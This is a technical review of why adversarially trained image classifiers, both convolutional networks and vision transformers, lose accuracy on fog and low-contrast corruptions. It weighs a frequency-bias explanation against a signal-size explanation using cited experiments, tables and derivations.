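$$h(C)=\mathbb{E}_X\!\left[\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}\right],$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter with a bandwidth of 27 and the average runs over the test images and all five severities. On a 32-pixel image, $H$ keeps 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 components, so pure Gaussian noise scores about 0.71. They plotted each corruption's score against the accuracy a network gained or lost relative to the standard one, and fitted a line. For the adversarially trained network the line slopes upwards, with gains on high-frequency corruptions and losses on low-frequency ones. The noise-trained and low-pass networks give similar lines.

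This measure leaves out the size of the change. A contrast reduction changes the image by $-(1-c)(x-\mu)$. The factor $1-c$ cancels in the ratio, so contrast has the same high-frequency share at severity 1 as at severity 5. That share therefore can't explain why the excess loss on contrast in the first experiments grew from nothing to 21 points over that range.

Adversarial training also causes different losses on corruptions with similar spectra. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, scored each CIFAR-10-C corruption by how far low frequencies dominate it. Gaussian noise scored 3.6, and the four highest scores were all between 12 and 13. They also trained a ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, both normally and adversarially, using projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 for the adversarial version. Adversarial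 training lowered its clean accuracy from 93.1% to 79.3%, a loss of 13.8 points. The table shows the loss on each of the four highest-scoring corruptions minus this clean loss.

| Corruption | Low-frequency score | Standard | Adversarially trained | Penalty | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.85 | 86.2 | 56.4 | 29.9 | 16.1 |
| Saturation | 12.28 | 89.3 | 76.3 | 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Contrast | 12.14 | 75.1 | 41.2 | 33.9 | 20.1 |
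| Brightness | 12.01 | 91.6 | 76.0 | 15.6 | 1.8 |

Saturation and brightness have almost the same score as contrast but almost no excess loss. If low-frequency content were the whole explanation, fog, contrast, saturation and brightness should all show an excess loss. Saturation and brightness may simply be weaker corruptions, since the standard network is more accurate on them. But fog and contrast also shrink the differences between light and dark parts of the image, while saturation and brightness mostly preserve them.

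(These results also make the contrast penalty itself more credible. It depended heavily on the choice of standard model in 2019, but here it is 34 points, and Chan and colleagues give a spread of only about one point for each of the two scores.)

### Training on noise that resembles fog

Yin and colleagues found a result that their explanation did not predict. If frequency determines which corruptions a network can handle, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should help with fog. To test this, they measured the typical strength of each wave in the fog corruption and generated random noise with the same strengths. They then trained a network on images containing this "fog noise".

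Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. The last figure is almost as low as the adversarially trained network's 44.2%. Yet the heat maps showed that fog noise had made the network more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended.

They reply that high and low frequencies are not symmetrical. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but would lose more by ignoring coarse variation. As evidence, they cite ImageNet networks that they trained on severely filtered images. Accuracy fell much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones, although a network could still classify over 50% of images correctly from fine detail that people can barely see.

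The asymmetry may explain why training on fog noise doesn't help much. It explains a 28-point loss less convincingly, particularly in a network that had become better at tolerating low-frequency waves. The reviewer who had questioned the bandwidths also doubted that fog noise was a good model of fog, and called the asymmetry argument "speculative musings". The published paper still presents the argument as a hypothesis and has no experiment designed to test it.

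The formula for fog supports the reviewer's doubt. Writing $k=m/(m+a)$ for the fraction of the photograph that remains, the change that fog makes is

$$x'-x=-(1-k)\,x+k\,a\,P .$$

The first term is a faded negative of the photograph, so adding it cancels part of the photograph. The second term is the cloud. Fog noise matches the combined strength of both terms, but each wave in it has a random value unrelated to the image, so it doesn't systematically cancel the photograph. A network trained on fog noise is therefore trained on strong photographs with interference on top, never on weakened ones. It may learn to ignore the faint, broad variation that it needs in real fog.

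### An explanation by signal size

This suggests a competing explanation, that fog and low contrast cause trouble mainly by making the useful signal small. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels, and when contrast falls far enough, all the differences are small.

For the strongest contrast corruption, we can turn this into a limit by a calculation from the definitions. Take two images $A$ and $B$ from different categories, with the same mean in each colour channel and pixel values between 0 and 1. After a reduction to contrast $c$, they differ by $c(A-B)$, so no pixel value differs by more than $c$. An adversary can move each image by up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel. The two sets of reachable images, called ε-balls, must therefore overlap once

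$$2\varepsilon\ge c .$$

At $c=0.05$, the strongest setting in ImageNet-C, an image halfway between the two faded pictures is within $\varepsilon$ of both when $\varepsilon=0.025$, or about 6.4/255. A classifier can assign that image only one label, so it can't be robustly correct on both pictures, regardless of its size or training time.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily fail on low contrast. The signal-size account holds only if a network's tolerance of small changes carries over from ordinary images to faded ones, but the training objective only requires robustness around the training images, most of which have ordinary contrast. A network could stretch the contrast of a faded image before classifying it. It would then classify faded images correctly but lose its robustness around them, which it was never trained to have.

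The limit also rarely applies at the usual budgets. On ImageNet, the usual budget of 4/255 is below the threshold even at the strongest contrast setting. At that setting, two faded images have overlapping ε-balls only if the originals differ by no more than 160 levels at every pixel, which is unlikely for two unrelated photographs. CIFAR-10-C reduces contrast less. Its strongest contrast factor is 0.15 in yamle's copy of the settings, which puts the threshold at about 19/255, well above the usual 8/255. The strict argument therefore cannot explain the losses that Ford and colleagues first measured.

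A less strict version of the argument comes closer to an explanation. Changing a faded image by $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as changing the original by $\varepsilon/c$ and then fading the result. The table lists $\varepsilon/c$, the equivalent budget on the original image, in units of 1/255.

| Severity | CIFAR-10-C, $c$ | Equivalent of 8/255 | ImageNet-C, $c$ | Equivalent of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
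| 1 | 0.75 | 10.7 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.30 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 26.7 | 0.10 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 53.3 | 0.05 | 80 |

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work showing that, on CIFAR-10, carefully chosen changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers and changes of 32/255 can turn one category into another. At contrast severity 5, a network that ignored every change of 8/255 would be ignoring differences that were larger than these before the contrast was reduced, but at severities 1 to 3 it would not. This roughly matches the excess losses on contrast in the first experiments, which stayed below 3 points up to severity 3, then rose to 7 at severity 4 and 21 at severity 5.

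Signal size explains less of the fog loss than of the contrast loss. Fog at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C scales a photograph whose brightest pixel is 1 by 0.40, the same factor as contrast at severity 3, but the penalty was 32 points for fog and only 12 for contrast. Much of the fog penalty must therefore come from the cloud that fog adds to the image. The frequency account helps explain this, because the cloud is a low-frequency pattern of the kind that the adversarially trained network handles badly.

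### Networks that ignore too much

Other work also supports the idea that robust training can make networks insensitive to meaningful differences. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. They looked for the reverse of an ordinary attack, a small change that makes a person see something else without changing the network's prediction.

They searched for such changes on the MNIST digits, the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust networks, and asked 40 people to label the altered images. When changes of up to 0.3 per pixel led people to read a different digit, an ordinary network gave the same label as people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with the same limit never did. In further tests, networks trained with larger limits matched people's labels less often.

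A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent this. One network they tested had a proof that its accuracy would stay at or above 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 50 digits that one of the researchers redrew by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied.

Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to show how training can produce a network like this without ruining its accuracy on normal test images. The model has two categories, $z=1$ and $z=-1$, and two features. The first, $x_1=z/2$, always determines the true category. The second, $x_2$, has size 1 and is only weakly related to the category in general, but in a curated dataset it nearly always has the right sign. A classifier that uses $x_2$ stays accurate on that dataset under changes of up to 0.99,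 even though a change of 0.5 can alter the true category. Robust training against large changes therefore favours the bigger feature over the more reliable one.

Faded photographs are a similar case. If nearly all training images have strong contrast, a network can rely on large signals and still classify them correctly. The parallel isn't exact, because the MNIST network ignores a change made to a normal image, while in fog a network would ignore what is left of a weakened one. None of these experiments tested fog or contrast.

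However, Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to find images from different categories that produce nearly the same values in the internal layers of robust networks, whereas such images are common for ordinary networks. They treat this as a separate matter because their own results concern the final answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) mentions other possible sources of excessive invariance, including the standard training loss and common network components, so adversarial training may not be the only cause.

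### Changing the frequency bias without an adversary

The most direct way to test the frequency account is to make a network depend on low frequencies without adversarial training, and then see whether it fails in fog. Chan and colleagues tried this in 2022. They used the Jacobian, which here means the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, a map of where small changes to the image would matter most. They took its Fourier transform and combined the strengths $M_i$ of the frequencies into a single score, which in one dimension is

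$$B_{\text{low}}=\prod_i M_i^{\alpha_i}.$$

The exponents $\alpha_i$ fall in equal steps from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest, so the score rises when low frequencies dominate. Adding $-\lambda\log B_{\text{low}}$ to the training loss pushes the network towards low frequencies, and reversing the sign of $\lambda$ pushes it towards high ones.

Regularizing a network towards low frequencies without adversarial training had little effect on fog and contrast. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 86.2% to 86.6% on fog and fell from 75.1% to 73.5% on contrast, while accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 48.7% to 54.3%. The contrast loss is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the 34-point penalty from adversarial training. Chan and colleagues point out that their regularized network did not concentrate its sensitivity at the very lowest frequencies, as adversarially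 trained networks did. Stronger regularization did concentrate it there, but lowered overall performance.

They also combined the method with a cheap form of adversarial training that takes a single attack step. This gave larger shifts:

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 0 |
| One-step adversarial, pushed towards high frequencies | 83.2 | 67.2 | 50.9 | not given |
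| One-step adversarial | 84.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 0.01 |
| One-step adversarial, pushed towards low frequencies | 79.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 46.3 |
| Multi-step adversarial | 79.3 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 49.6 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast fell, as the frequency account predicts. But pushing the network towards low frequencies also raised its robust accuracy from almost zero to 46%, so we can't tell whether the frequency shift or the robustness lowered the fog score. Clean accuracy also fell by 5 points, which is enough to account for most of the 6-point fall on fog and all of the 2-point fall on contrast.

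The signal-size account also has trouble explaining the plain one-step network. A strong attack defeats this network on nearly every image, so it clearly does not ignore all small changes, yet it loses 31 points on contrast. If signal size is the right explanation, it must be because networks can develop a general tendency to ignore faint detail without gaining any real robustness to attack.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, provide a sharper test. They also start from the gradient of the loss, and prove that its Fourier transform equals the gradient with respect to the image's frequencies. The power at each distance $k$ from the centre of the spectrum, divided by the total, gives

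$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|F(u,v)|^2},$$

where $F$ is the transformed gradient and $r(u,v)$ is the distance of a component from the centre. They call the average of these shares over many images the network's Fourier sensitivity. Unlike a heat map, it needs no choice of wave strength. It confirms that adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to low frequencies, across several datasets and architectures. Standard networks peak at middle frequencies on ImageNet and at high ones on CIFAR-10.

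They then trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 random ImageNet categories with a penalty on unwanted frequencies. Their low-frequency penalty sums $P_k$ over all $k$ above a sixth of the image width. For comparison, they trained one network on noisy images and another adversarially, with an $L_2$ budget of 3. The table shows accuracy on clean images and on images corrupted at severity 2, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

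| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Low-frequency penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 84.4 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Low-frequency penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 83.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Spread over all frequencies, $\lambda=0.5$ | 88.5 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

On ImageNet photographs, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 31 points on fog and 22 on contrast, but only 3 on clean images. The extra loss on fog and contrast is much clearer than on CIFAR-10-C, though this task is small, with only 25 categories.

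The networks with a forced low-frequency bias show no such loss, even though they do use low frequencies. When the researchers removed all but the coarsest components of clean test images, those within 20 steps of the centre of the spectrum, the low-frequency network got 67.8% right, compared with 54.3% for the adversarially trained one and 54.2% for the standard one. So a network can depend on low frequencies at least as much as an adversarially trained one, by this test, and still do about as well in fog as a standard network.

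The frequency account might still hold if "low" is defined more narrowly than it is here. On an image 224 pixels wide, the penalty allows waves with up to 37 cycles across the picture, and fog is much coarser than that. Adversarially trained networks may depend on only the few broadest waves, which would fit the narrow band where Yin and colleagues found the clearest weakness. But that is a narrower claim than saying low-frequency bias causes the loss.

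Adversarial training also requires a network to react less to small changes, whereas the low-frequency penalty only redistributes its sensitivity across frequencies. Fourier sensitivity doesn't capture this difference because it measures each frequency's share, not how strongly the network reacts overall. The experiment therefore fits the idea that adversarially trained networks need a strong signal. But accuracy falls more than we would expect from the training budget. At severity 2 the contrast factor is 0.3, so an $L_2$ budget of 3 is equivalent to 10 on the original image. In the two ImageNet examples that Tramèr and colleagues show, replacing the object with a fruit took changes of 19 and 22, so the network seems to be insensitive to larger changes than its training required.

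### Other evidence on frequency bias

Later studies give mixed support to the idea that low-frequency bias makes a network robust. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) used a different regularizer that made networks rely more on low frequencies, and accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10-C improved mainly on high-frequency corruptions, as Yin and colleagues would expect. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), however, a standard penalty on large weights pushed a network towards low frequencies, and the network did better on low-resolution images but worse under Gaussian noise. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), networks trained on blurred images shifted further towards low frequencies than networks trained to imitate brain responses, but gained less robustness to attack.

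*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) is the most relevant recent study on fog. It covers tasks where texture identifies the category. Networks trained normally on these tasks relied on low-frequency shortcuts, and fog at severity 1 disrupted them. Removing low-frequency components from the images raised accuracy on corrupted images by up to 40%, which resembles the ImageNet result with the high-pass filter. This shows that dependence on low frequencies can hurt accuracy in fog, but not that it is why adversarially trained networks do worse there.

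Researchers have also proposed several properties as general explanations of robustness, including frequency bias and a preference for shape over texture. Gavrikov and Keuper examined such properties across ImageNet models in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), large-scale evaluations like theirs show that several of these explanations do not hold.

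### What the two accounts predict

The frequency account predicts a smaller penalty for larger models only if their extra capacity changes which frequencies they use. A large network might learn to use coarse and fine detail together even under attack. But if its heat map looks like that of a small adversarially trained network, it should have the same trouble with fog.

If the signal-size account is right, extra capacity can't help where the ε-balls around images of different classes overlap, but they seldom overlap at the usual budgets. Where they don't, a larger network has more room to learn a separate way of handling faint images. It would probably need to see such images during training, so on this account the variety of the training data should matter more than the number of parameters.

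Under both accounts, a smaller budget should reduce the penalty. The signal-size account also implies that the accuracy loss from low contrast should depend mainly on the ratio $\varepsilon/c$. A network trained at 2/255 should lose about as much at $c=0.05$ as a similar network trained at 4/255 loses at $c=0.10$, after adjusting for their different clean accuracies. The frequency account gives no reason to expect this match. Testing it would require results at each severity for a few networks adversarially trained with different budgets.

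The explanations differ most on the effect of contrast augmentation, which means adding faded images to the training data. If the problem is dependence on low frequencies, faded images may not fix it, and the fog-noise experiment suggests that training on a low-frequency change can even reduce accuracy. But training on faded images should help directly with low contrast, and partly with fog, if the problem is faint signals.

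If the adversary also attacks the faded images with the full budget, the network would be trained to ignore changes large enough to alter the category, because at $c=0.15$ a budget of 8/255 is equivalent to 53/255 on the original image. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar conflict on MNIST when they let the adversary rotate and shift the digits as well as change the pixels. The networks' labels matched people's more often than before, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. Shrinking the budget in proportion to the contrast, to $c\,\varepsilon$, would remove the conflict for faded images. The network would then be less robust around them in absolute terms, but the adversary's changes would be just as large relative to the image's contrast.

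## Do adversarially trained transformers still rely on low frequencies?

Adversarially trained transformers still rely on low frequencies, according to the main published measurement. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced how much fine detail a model needs, in transformers as well as in convolutional networks. If reliance on low frequencies explains why adversarial training hurts accuracy on fog and low contrast, this finding is evidence against the penalty being much smaller in large models. But a model that needs little fine detail won't necessarily fail when fog disturbs the coarse detail, and there is less evidence that it does.

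### How much detail a model needs

Liu and colleagues pass each image through a low-pass filter, starting with one so narrow that only the broadest variation remains. They widen it step by step and record the smallest bandwidth $f_c(x)$ at which the model classifies the image correctly. The average over the $N'$ images that the model gets right without any filter is its frequency bias:

$$f_{bias}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i).$$

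A low score means coarse detail is usually enough. The table gives the scores for standard and adversarially trained models. Model sizes are in millions of parameters and come from Liu and colleagues. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Swin and XCiT are transformers. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges patches as it goes deeper, while XCiT's attention mixes the channels of the image representation instead of its patches.

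| Model | Size | Standard | Adversarially trained | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 5.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 28.1 | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| ViT-S | 21 | 29.1 | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| ViT-B | 83 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 7.2 |
| XCiT-S | 45 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 4.5 |
| XCiT-M | 80 | 28.0 | 24.6 | 3.4 |
| XCiT-L | 180 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 2.9 |
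| Swin-S | 47 | 30.5 | 21.6 | 8.9 |
| Swin-B | 84 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 6.5 |
| Swin-L | 187 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 4.1 |

Part of the drop could come from the choice of images. Each average covers only the images that model gets right, and an adversarially trained model gets fewer right. Those are presumably the easier images, which may need less detail. But this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because ViT-B has one of the larger drops even though its two sets of images should be similar in difficulty. Its clean accuracy is 75.8% when trained only on ImageNet and 73.4% when adversarially trained.

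### Model size and pretraining

The drop shrinks with size in every family except ViT. But in the Swin models, nearly all of the shrinkage comes from the standard models, whose scores fall from 30.5 to 24.9 as size increases. The adversarially trained ones barely change, and the largest needs slightly less fine detail than the smallest. ConvNeXt shows much the same pattern. Larger adversarially trained models need more fine detail than smaller ones only in XCiT and the two ResNets.

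Pretraining is another confounder. The only standard Swin-L in the study was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while Swin-S and Swin-B were included both with and without that pretraining. The drop from 28.1 for Swin-B to 24.9 for Swin-L may therefore be due more to the roughly 13 million extra images than to the extra parameters.

The adversarially trained Swin-B and ViT-B apparently started from random weights, since their accuracies match those of the versions without pretraining in Liu and colleagues' comparison of training methods. Liu and colleagues also adversarially trained a Swin-B from an ImageNet-21k checkpoint. Its robust accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 57.3% without pretraining, but they don't report its frequency bias. Measuring it would have shown whether pretraining changes which frequencies an adversarially trained transformer uses.

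The XCiT pairs are the least well matched. The adversarially trained XCiTs came from another research group. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) lists that group's models at 26, 46 and 104 million parameters, whereas Liu and colleagues give sizes of 45, 80 and 180 million. Liu and colleagues may therefore have compared standard XCiTs with adversarially trained ones about half the size.

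Training recipes can differ within the other pairs too. Liu and colleagues collected most of the standard models already trained, but did most of the adversarial training themselves, using RandAugment, MixUp and label smoothing. The direction of the effect is consistent enough to believe, but the exact size of each drop is less reliable.

### Less use of fine detail

Gavrikov and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training makes transformers worse at using fine detail without making them better at using coarse detail. The researchers tested models on filtered photographs from 16 broad categories and compared their accuracy with people's. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the filter settings at which people scored above 20%. The adversarially trained models were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

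| Model | Fine detail only | Coarse detail only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 33.7 | 39.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 30.7 | 38.5 |
| XCiT-S12, standard | 69.8 | 46.7 |
| XCiT-S12, adversarially trained | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| XCiT-M12, adversarially trained | 36.8 | 39.1 |
| XCiT-L12, adversarially trained | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| People | 46.4 | 56.1 |

The standard XCiT-S12 recognizes objects from fine detail far better than people do. Adversarial training cuts its accuracy on fine detail by almost half. It also lowers accuracy on coarse detail by 7 points, but on ordinary colour photographs by only 2.

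This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained XCiTs need less detail. However, the two studies average over different filters, and Liu and colleagues count only images that the model classifies correctly without filtering. Both results fit a model that relies relatively more on coarse detail because it has lost much of its ability to use finer detail.

The largest adversarially trained XCiT scores about 5 points higher on fine detail than the smallest, which fits the rising XCiT scores in Liu and colleagues' table. It still scores 28 points below the small standard model.

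### Standard transformers

Some researchers argue that transformers favour low frequencies even without adversarial training, because self-attention smooths out differences between patches. It replaces each patch's representation with a weighted average of values from all the patches, using positive weights that add up to 1. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) found that self-attention layers in trained networks nearly always weakened the high-frequency part of the internal representation, except near the input, while the layers between them strengthened it.

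*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues from theory that the parts of a transformer other than attention, such as the skip connections that carry a layer's input past it, slow the loss of high frequencies. But they amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor, so the high ones still fade relative to the low ones as the network gets deeper.

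These arguments concern frequencies across the grid of patches, which differ somewhat from frequencies in the photograph. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives a grid 14 patches wide, which can represent at most 7 cycles across the picture. The network encodes finer detail within each patch, such as fur or brickwork, in that patch's list of numbers before attention begins. Averaging the codes of several furry patches still gives a code for fur, so smoothing across patches doesn't necessarily remove information about texture.

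Park and Kim tested this more directly by adding random noise from narrow frequency bands to images. Low-frequency noise did the most harm to a ViT, while high-frequency noise did the most harm to a ResNet. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that convolutional networks depend more than ViTs on high-frequency texture, based on their accuracy on low-pass filtered ImageNet images.

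But the pattern varies among transformers. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), Swin and two other newer designs matched ViT-B on coarse detail and beat it on fine detail. The paper attributes this to features such as convolution-like operations and representations at several scales. Liu and colleagues' results agree, with the standard ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B both scoring 28.1. If a modern convolutional network needs no more fine detail than transformers do, self-attention can't be the only reason transformers need less of it than a ResNet-50.

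### Which frequencies attacks use

Another way to find out what a model relies on is to test which frequencies in an attack cause its errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, computed attacks on several networks, then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters that let through progressively higher frequencies. With only the coarsest detail left, standard convolutional networks did about equally well on attacked and clean images. As the filter widened, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero, because the harmful part of the attack was at middle and high frequencies.

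Standard transformers, by contrast, were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones when only low frequencies remained. The models tested were ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B (a ViT trained with strong augmentation). Low and middle frequencies also caused much of the accuracy loss in the study's adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet-28-10. But Chen and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained transformer, and all their images were small.

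*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares attacks on a standard and an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. The attack on the standard model drew more on middle frequencies. The paper's main ImageNet models start from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, so this is recent evidence from the kind of pretrained transformer that people now use. However, the comparison is of the attacks' spectra and doesn't measure how much either model relies on coarse detail.

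The type of pretraining may also matter. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks pretrained to reconstruct missing pixels did worse after adversarial training than networks pretrained on labels. That work attributed the difference to heavier use of middle and high frequencies.

Their method suggests that a robust classifier can be less sensitive to low frequencies. During adversarial training, they also push the classifier's internal representation towards that of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. On CIFAR-10, this made the classifier less sensitive to small changes overall, with the largest reduction at low frequencies. A Wide ResNet-28-10 trained this way gained about a point in clean accuracy and slightly less than a point in robust accuracy.

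### When low contrast distorts the measurement

In one set of experiments, adversarial training appeared to widen the range of frequencies a network uses. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to grey photographs, one octave (a doubling of frequency) at a time, and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide. Among 76 networks, the bands ranged from 2.3 octaves for a ViT-B to nearly 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and stronger adversarial training went with wider bands.

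However, they had cut the contrast of the photographs to 20% before adding the noise. Adversarially trained networks already do poorly on such images, so noise at almost any frequency can push them below the threshold. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* repeated the test on ResNet-50s but divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. The trend reversed, and the adversarially trained networks clustered at the narrow end.

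The repeat also used more images and all 1,000 categories, so the division may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, a weakness to low contrast can evidently look like sensitivity to many frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues point out that adding noise gives different results from filtering the image, even in people.

### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. They called this adversarial, but it is ordinary augmentation with a fixed corruption, not Lp adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't address this question.

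Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on newly blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Gains did not carry over between blur and noise, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. By this measure, blurred and unblurred images were about as similar after fine-tuning as before, but the fine-tuned model reached the correct category at an earlier layer.

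They call blur a low-frequency corruption, presumably because it preserves low frequencies. But blur removes fine detail, which is almost the opposite of what fog does. Their results therefore provide little evidence about fog, except as a reason to doubt that training on one corruption will help with a very different one.

### Why a low-frequency bias doesn't establish a loss

Liu and colleagues' score measures how well a model copes when fine detail is missing. Fog and low contrast leave the model with a different problem. For contrast, the two are close to independent. Let $F$ be a low-pass filter that keeps the average brightness $\mu$. Filtering a faded image gives the same result as fading a filtered one:

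$$F\big(c\,(x-\mu)+\mu\big)=c\,(Fx-\mu)+\mu .$$

Lowering contrast weakens coarse and fine detail by the same factor. A network that blurred every image, stretched its contrast to a standard level and then classified it would score very low on frequency bias and lose almost no accuracy when contrast dropped. A network that looked for faint texture but ignored anything below a fixed strength could score high and still fail on faded images.

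Gavrikov and colleagues suggest another way adversarial training could hurt accuracy on low-contrast images. Attacked images have nearly the same spectrum as ordinary photographs, so training on more of them could make a model worse at images with a different spectrum, which they say include low-contrast images. But lowering contrast weakens every frequency by the same proportion, except for the average brightness, which stays the same. They acknowledge that frequency doesn't explain everything. On photographs redrawn in artistic styles, adversarial training raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 34% to 43% but lowers XCiT-S12's from 58% to 49%.

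The link is stronger for fog, because the cloud is mostly low-frequency. A typical photograph has about the same energy in each octave, while in the roughest ImageNet-C fog the cloud's strength falls by about half with each finer octave. By a rough calculation, detail one octave finer is therefore about twice as clear relative to the cloud.

Adversarial training lowers ViT-B's score from 28.5 to 21.3, or by 0.4 octaves. At the finest detail the model needs, the fog is therefore about a third stronger relative to the photograph. That would be a moderate disadvantage, and smoother fog would make it larger. For comparison, the fog's strength setting doubles between severities 1 and 5. The calculation assumes that a model mostly uses detail near its minimum bandwidth, which may be wrong.

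Comparisons across many models don't show that a low-frequency bias is harmful in itself. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, a stronger low-frequency bias correlated with lower accuracy on corrupted and unusually difficult images among adversarially trained ResNet-50s, but with higher accuracy among the other ResNet-50s. The adversarially trained networks differed only in the attack used in training, so a larger attack budget could have caused both the stronger bias and the lower accuracy. The results are also averages over many corruptions, so fog and contrast contribute little to them.

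In Liu and colleagues' table, the standard Swin-L scores 24.9, the same as the adversarially trained ResNet-101 and slightly lower than the adversarially trained XCiT-L. These scores suggest a more specific check. If needing little fine detail were enough to reduce accuracy in fog, the standard Swin-L should lose about as much accuracy there as those two models do, relative to its accuracy on clean images.

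## How do adversarially trained transformers and pretrained models score on fog and contrast?

The clearest measurement of an adversarially trained transformer on fog and low contrast shows much lower accuracy on both. In *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer*, Berrios and Deza (2022) fine-tuned a transformer called CrossViT on attacked ImageNet photographs. It made 27% more errors on clean images, 49% more on low-contrast images and 68% more on foggy images than the same model fine-tuned without attacks. For better-known adversarially trained transformers, such as Swin and XCiT, Liu and colleagues give scores averaged over all 15 corruptions, so the fog scores can't be worked out.

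### A transformer fine-tuned on attacked images

Berrios and Deza tested common corruptions as a side experiment while seeking a model whose internal activity predicts recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. They started from a released CrossViT-18 that already classified ImageNet well. CrossViT processes an image in two branches, one with small patches and one with larger ones, and combines the results. They fine-tuned copies of the model for five epochs (passes through the training images) on rotated images, attacked images, or images that were both rotated and attacked. The attack took a single step from a random starting point, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, half the usual one on ImageNet.

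Training on attacked images alone did not produce a robust model. That model scored 59.9% under a one-step attack of 2/255 but 2.1% under a 20-step attack. The model trained on images that were both rotated and attacked scored 54.2% under the same 20-step attack and 31.7% at 4/255. The soundest comparison is therefore between this robust model and the one fine-tuned on rotated images without attacks. These two may also differ in their use of greyscale, since the paper mentions converting a quarter of the training images only for the robust model.

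Berrios and Deza report the error on each corruption as a percentage of AlexNet's error, as in the formula for mCE. Dividing one model's score by another's cancels AlexNet's error, so the last column of the table gives the ratio of the robust model's error to the rotation-only model's error.

| Corruption | Released model | Rotated images | Rotated and attacked images | Ratio of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
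| Fog | 37.2 | 64.3 | 107.9 | 1.68 |
| Contrast | 37.0 | 67.6 | 100.4 | 1.49 |
| Defocus blur | 61.2 | 75.7 | 90.2 | 1.19 |
| Brightness | 41.5 | 54.7 | 65.0 | 1.19 |
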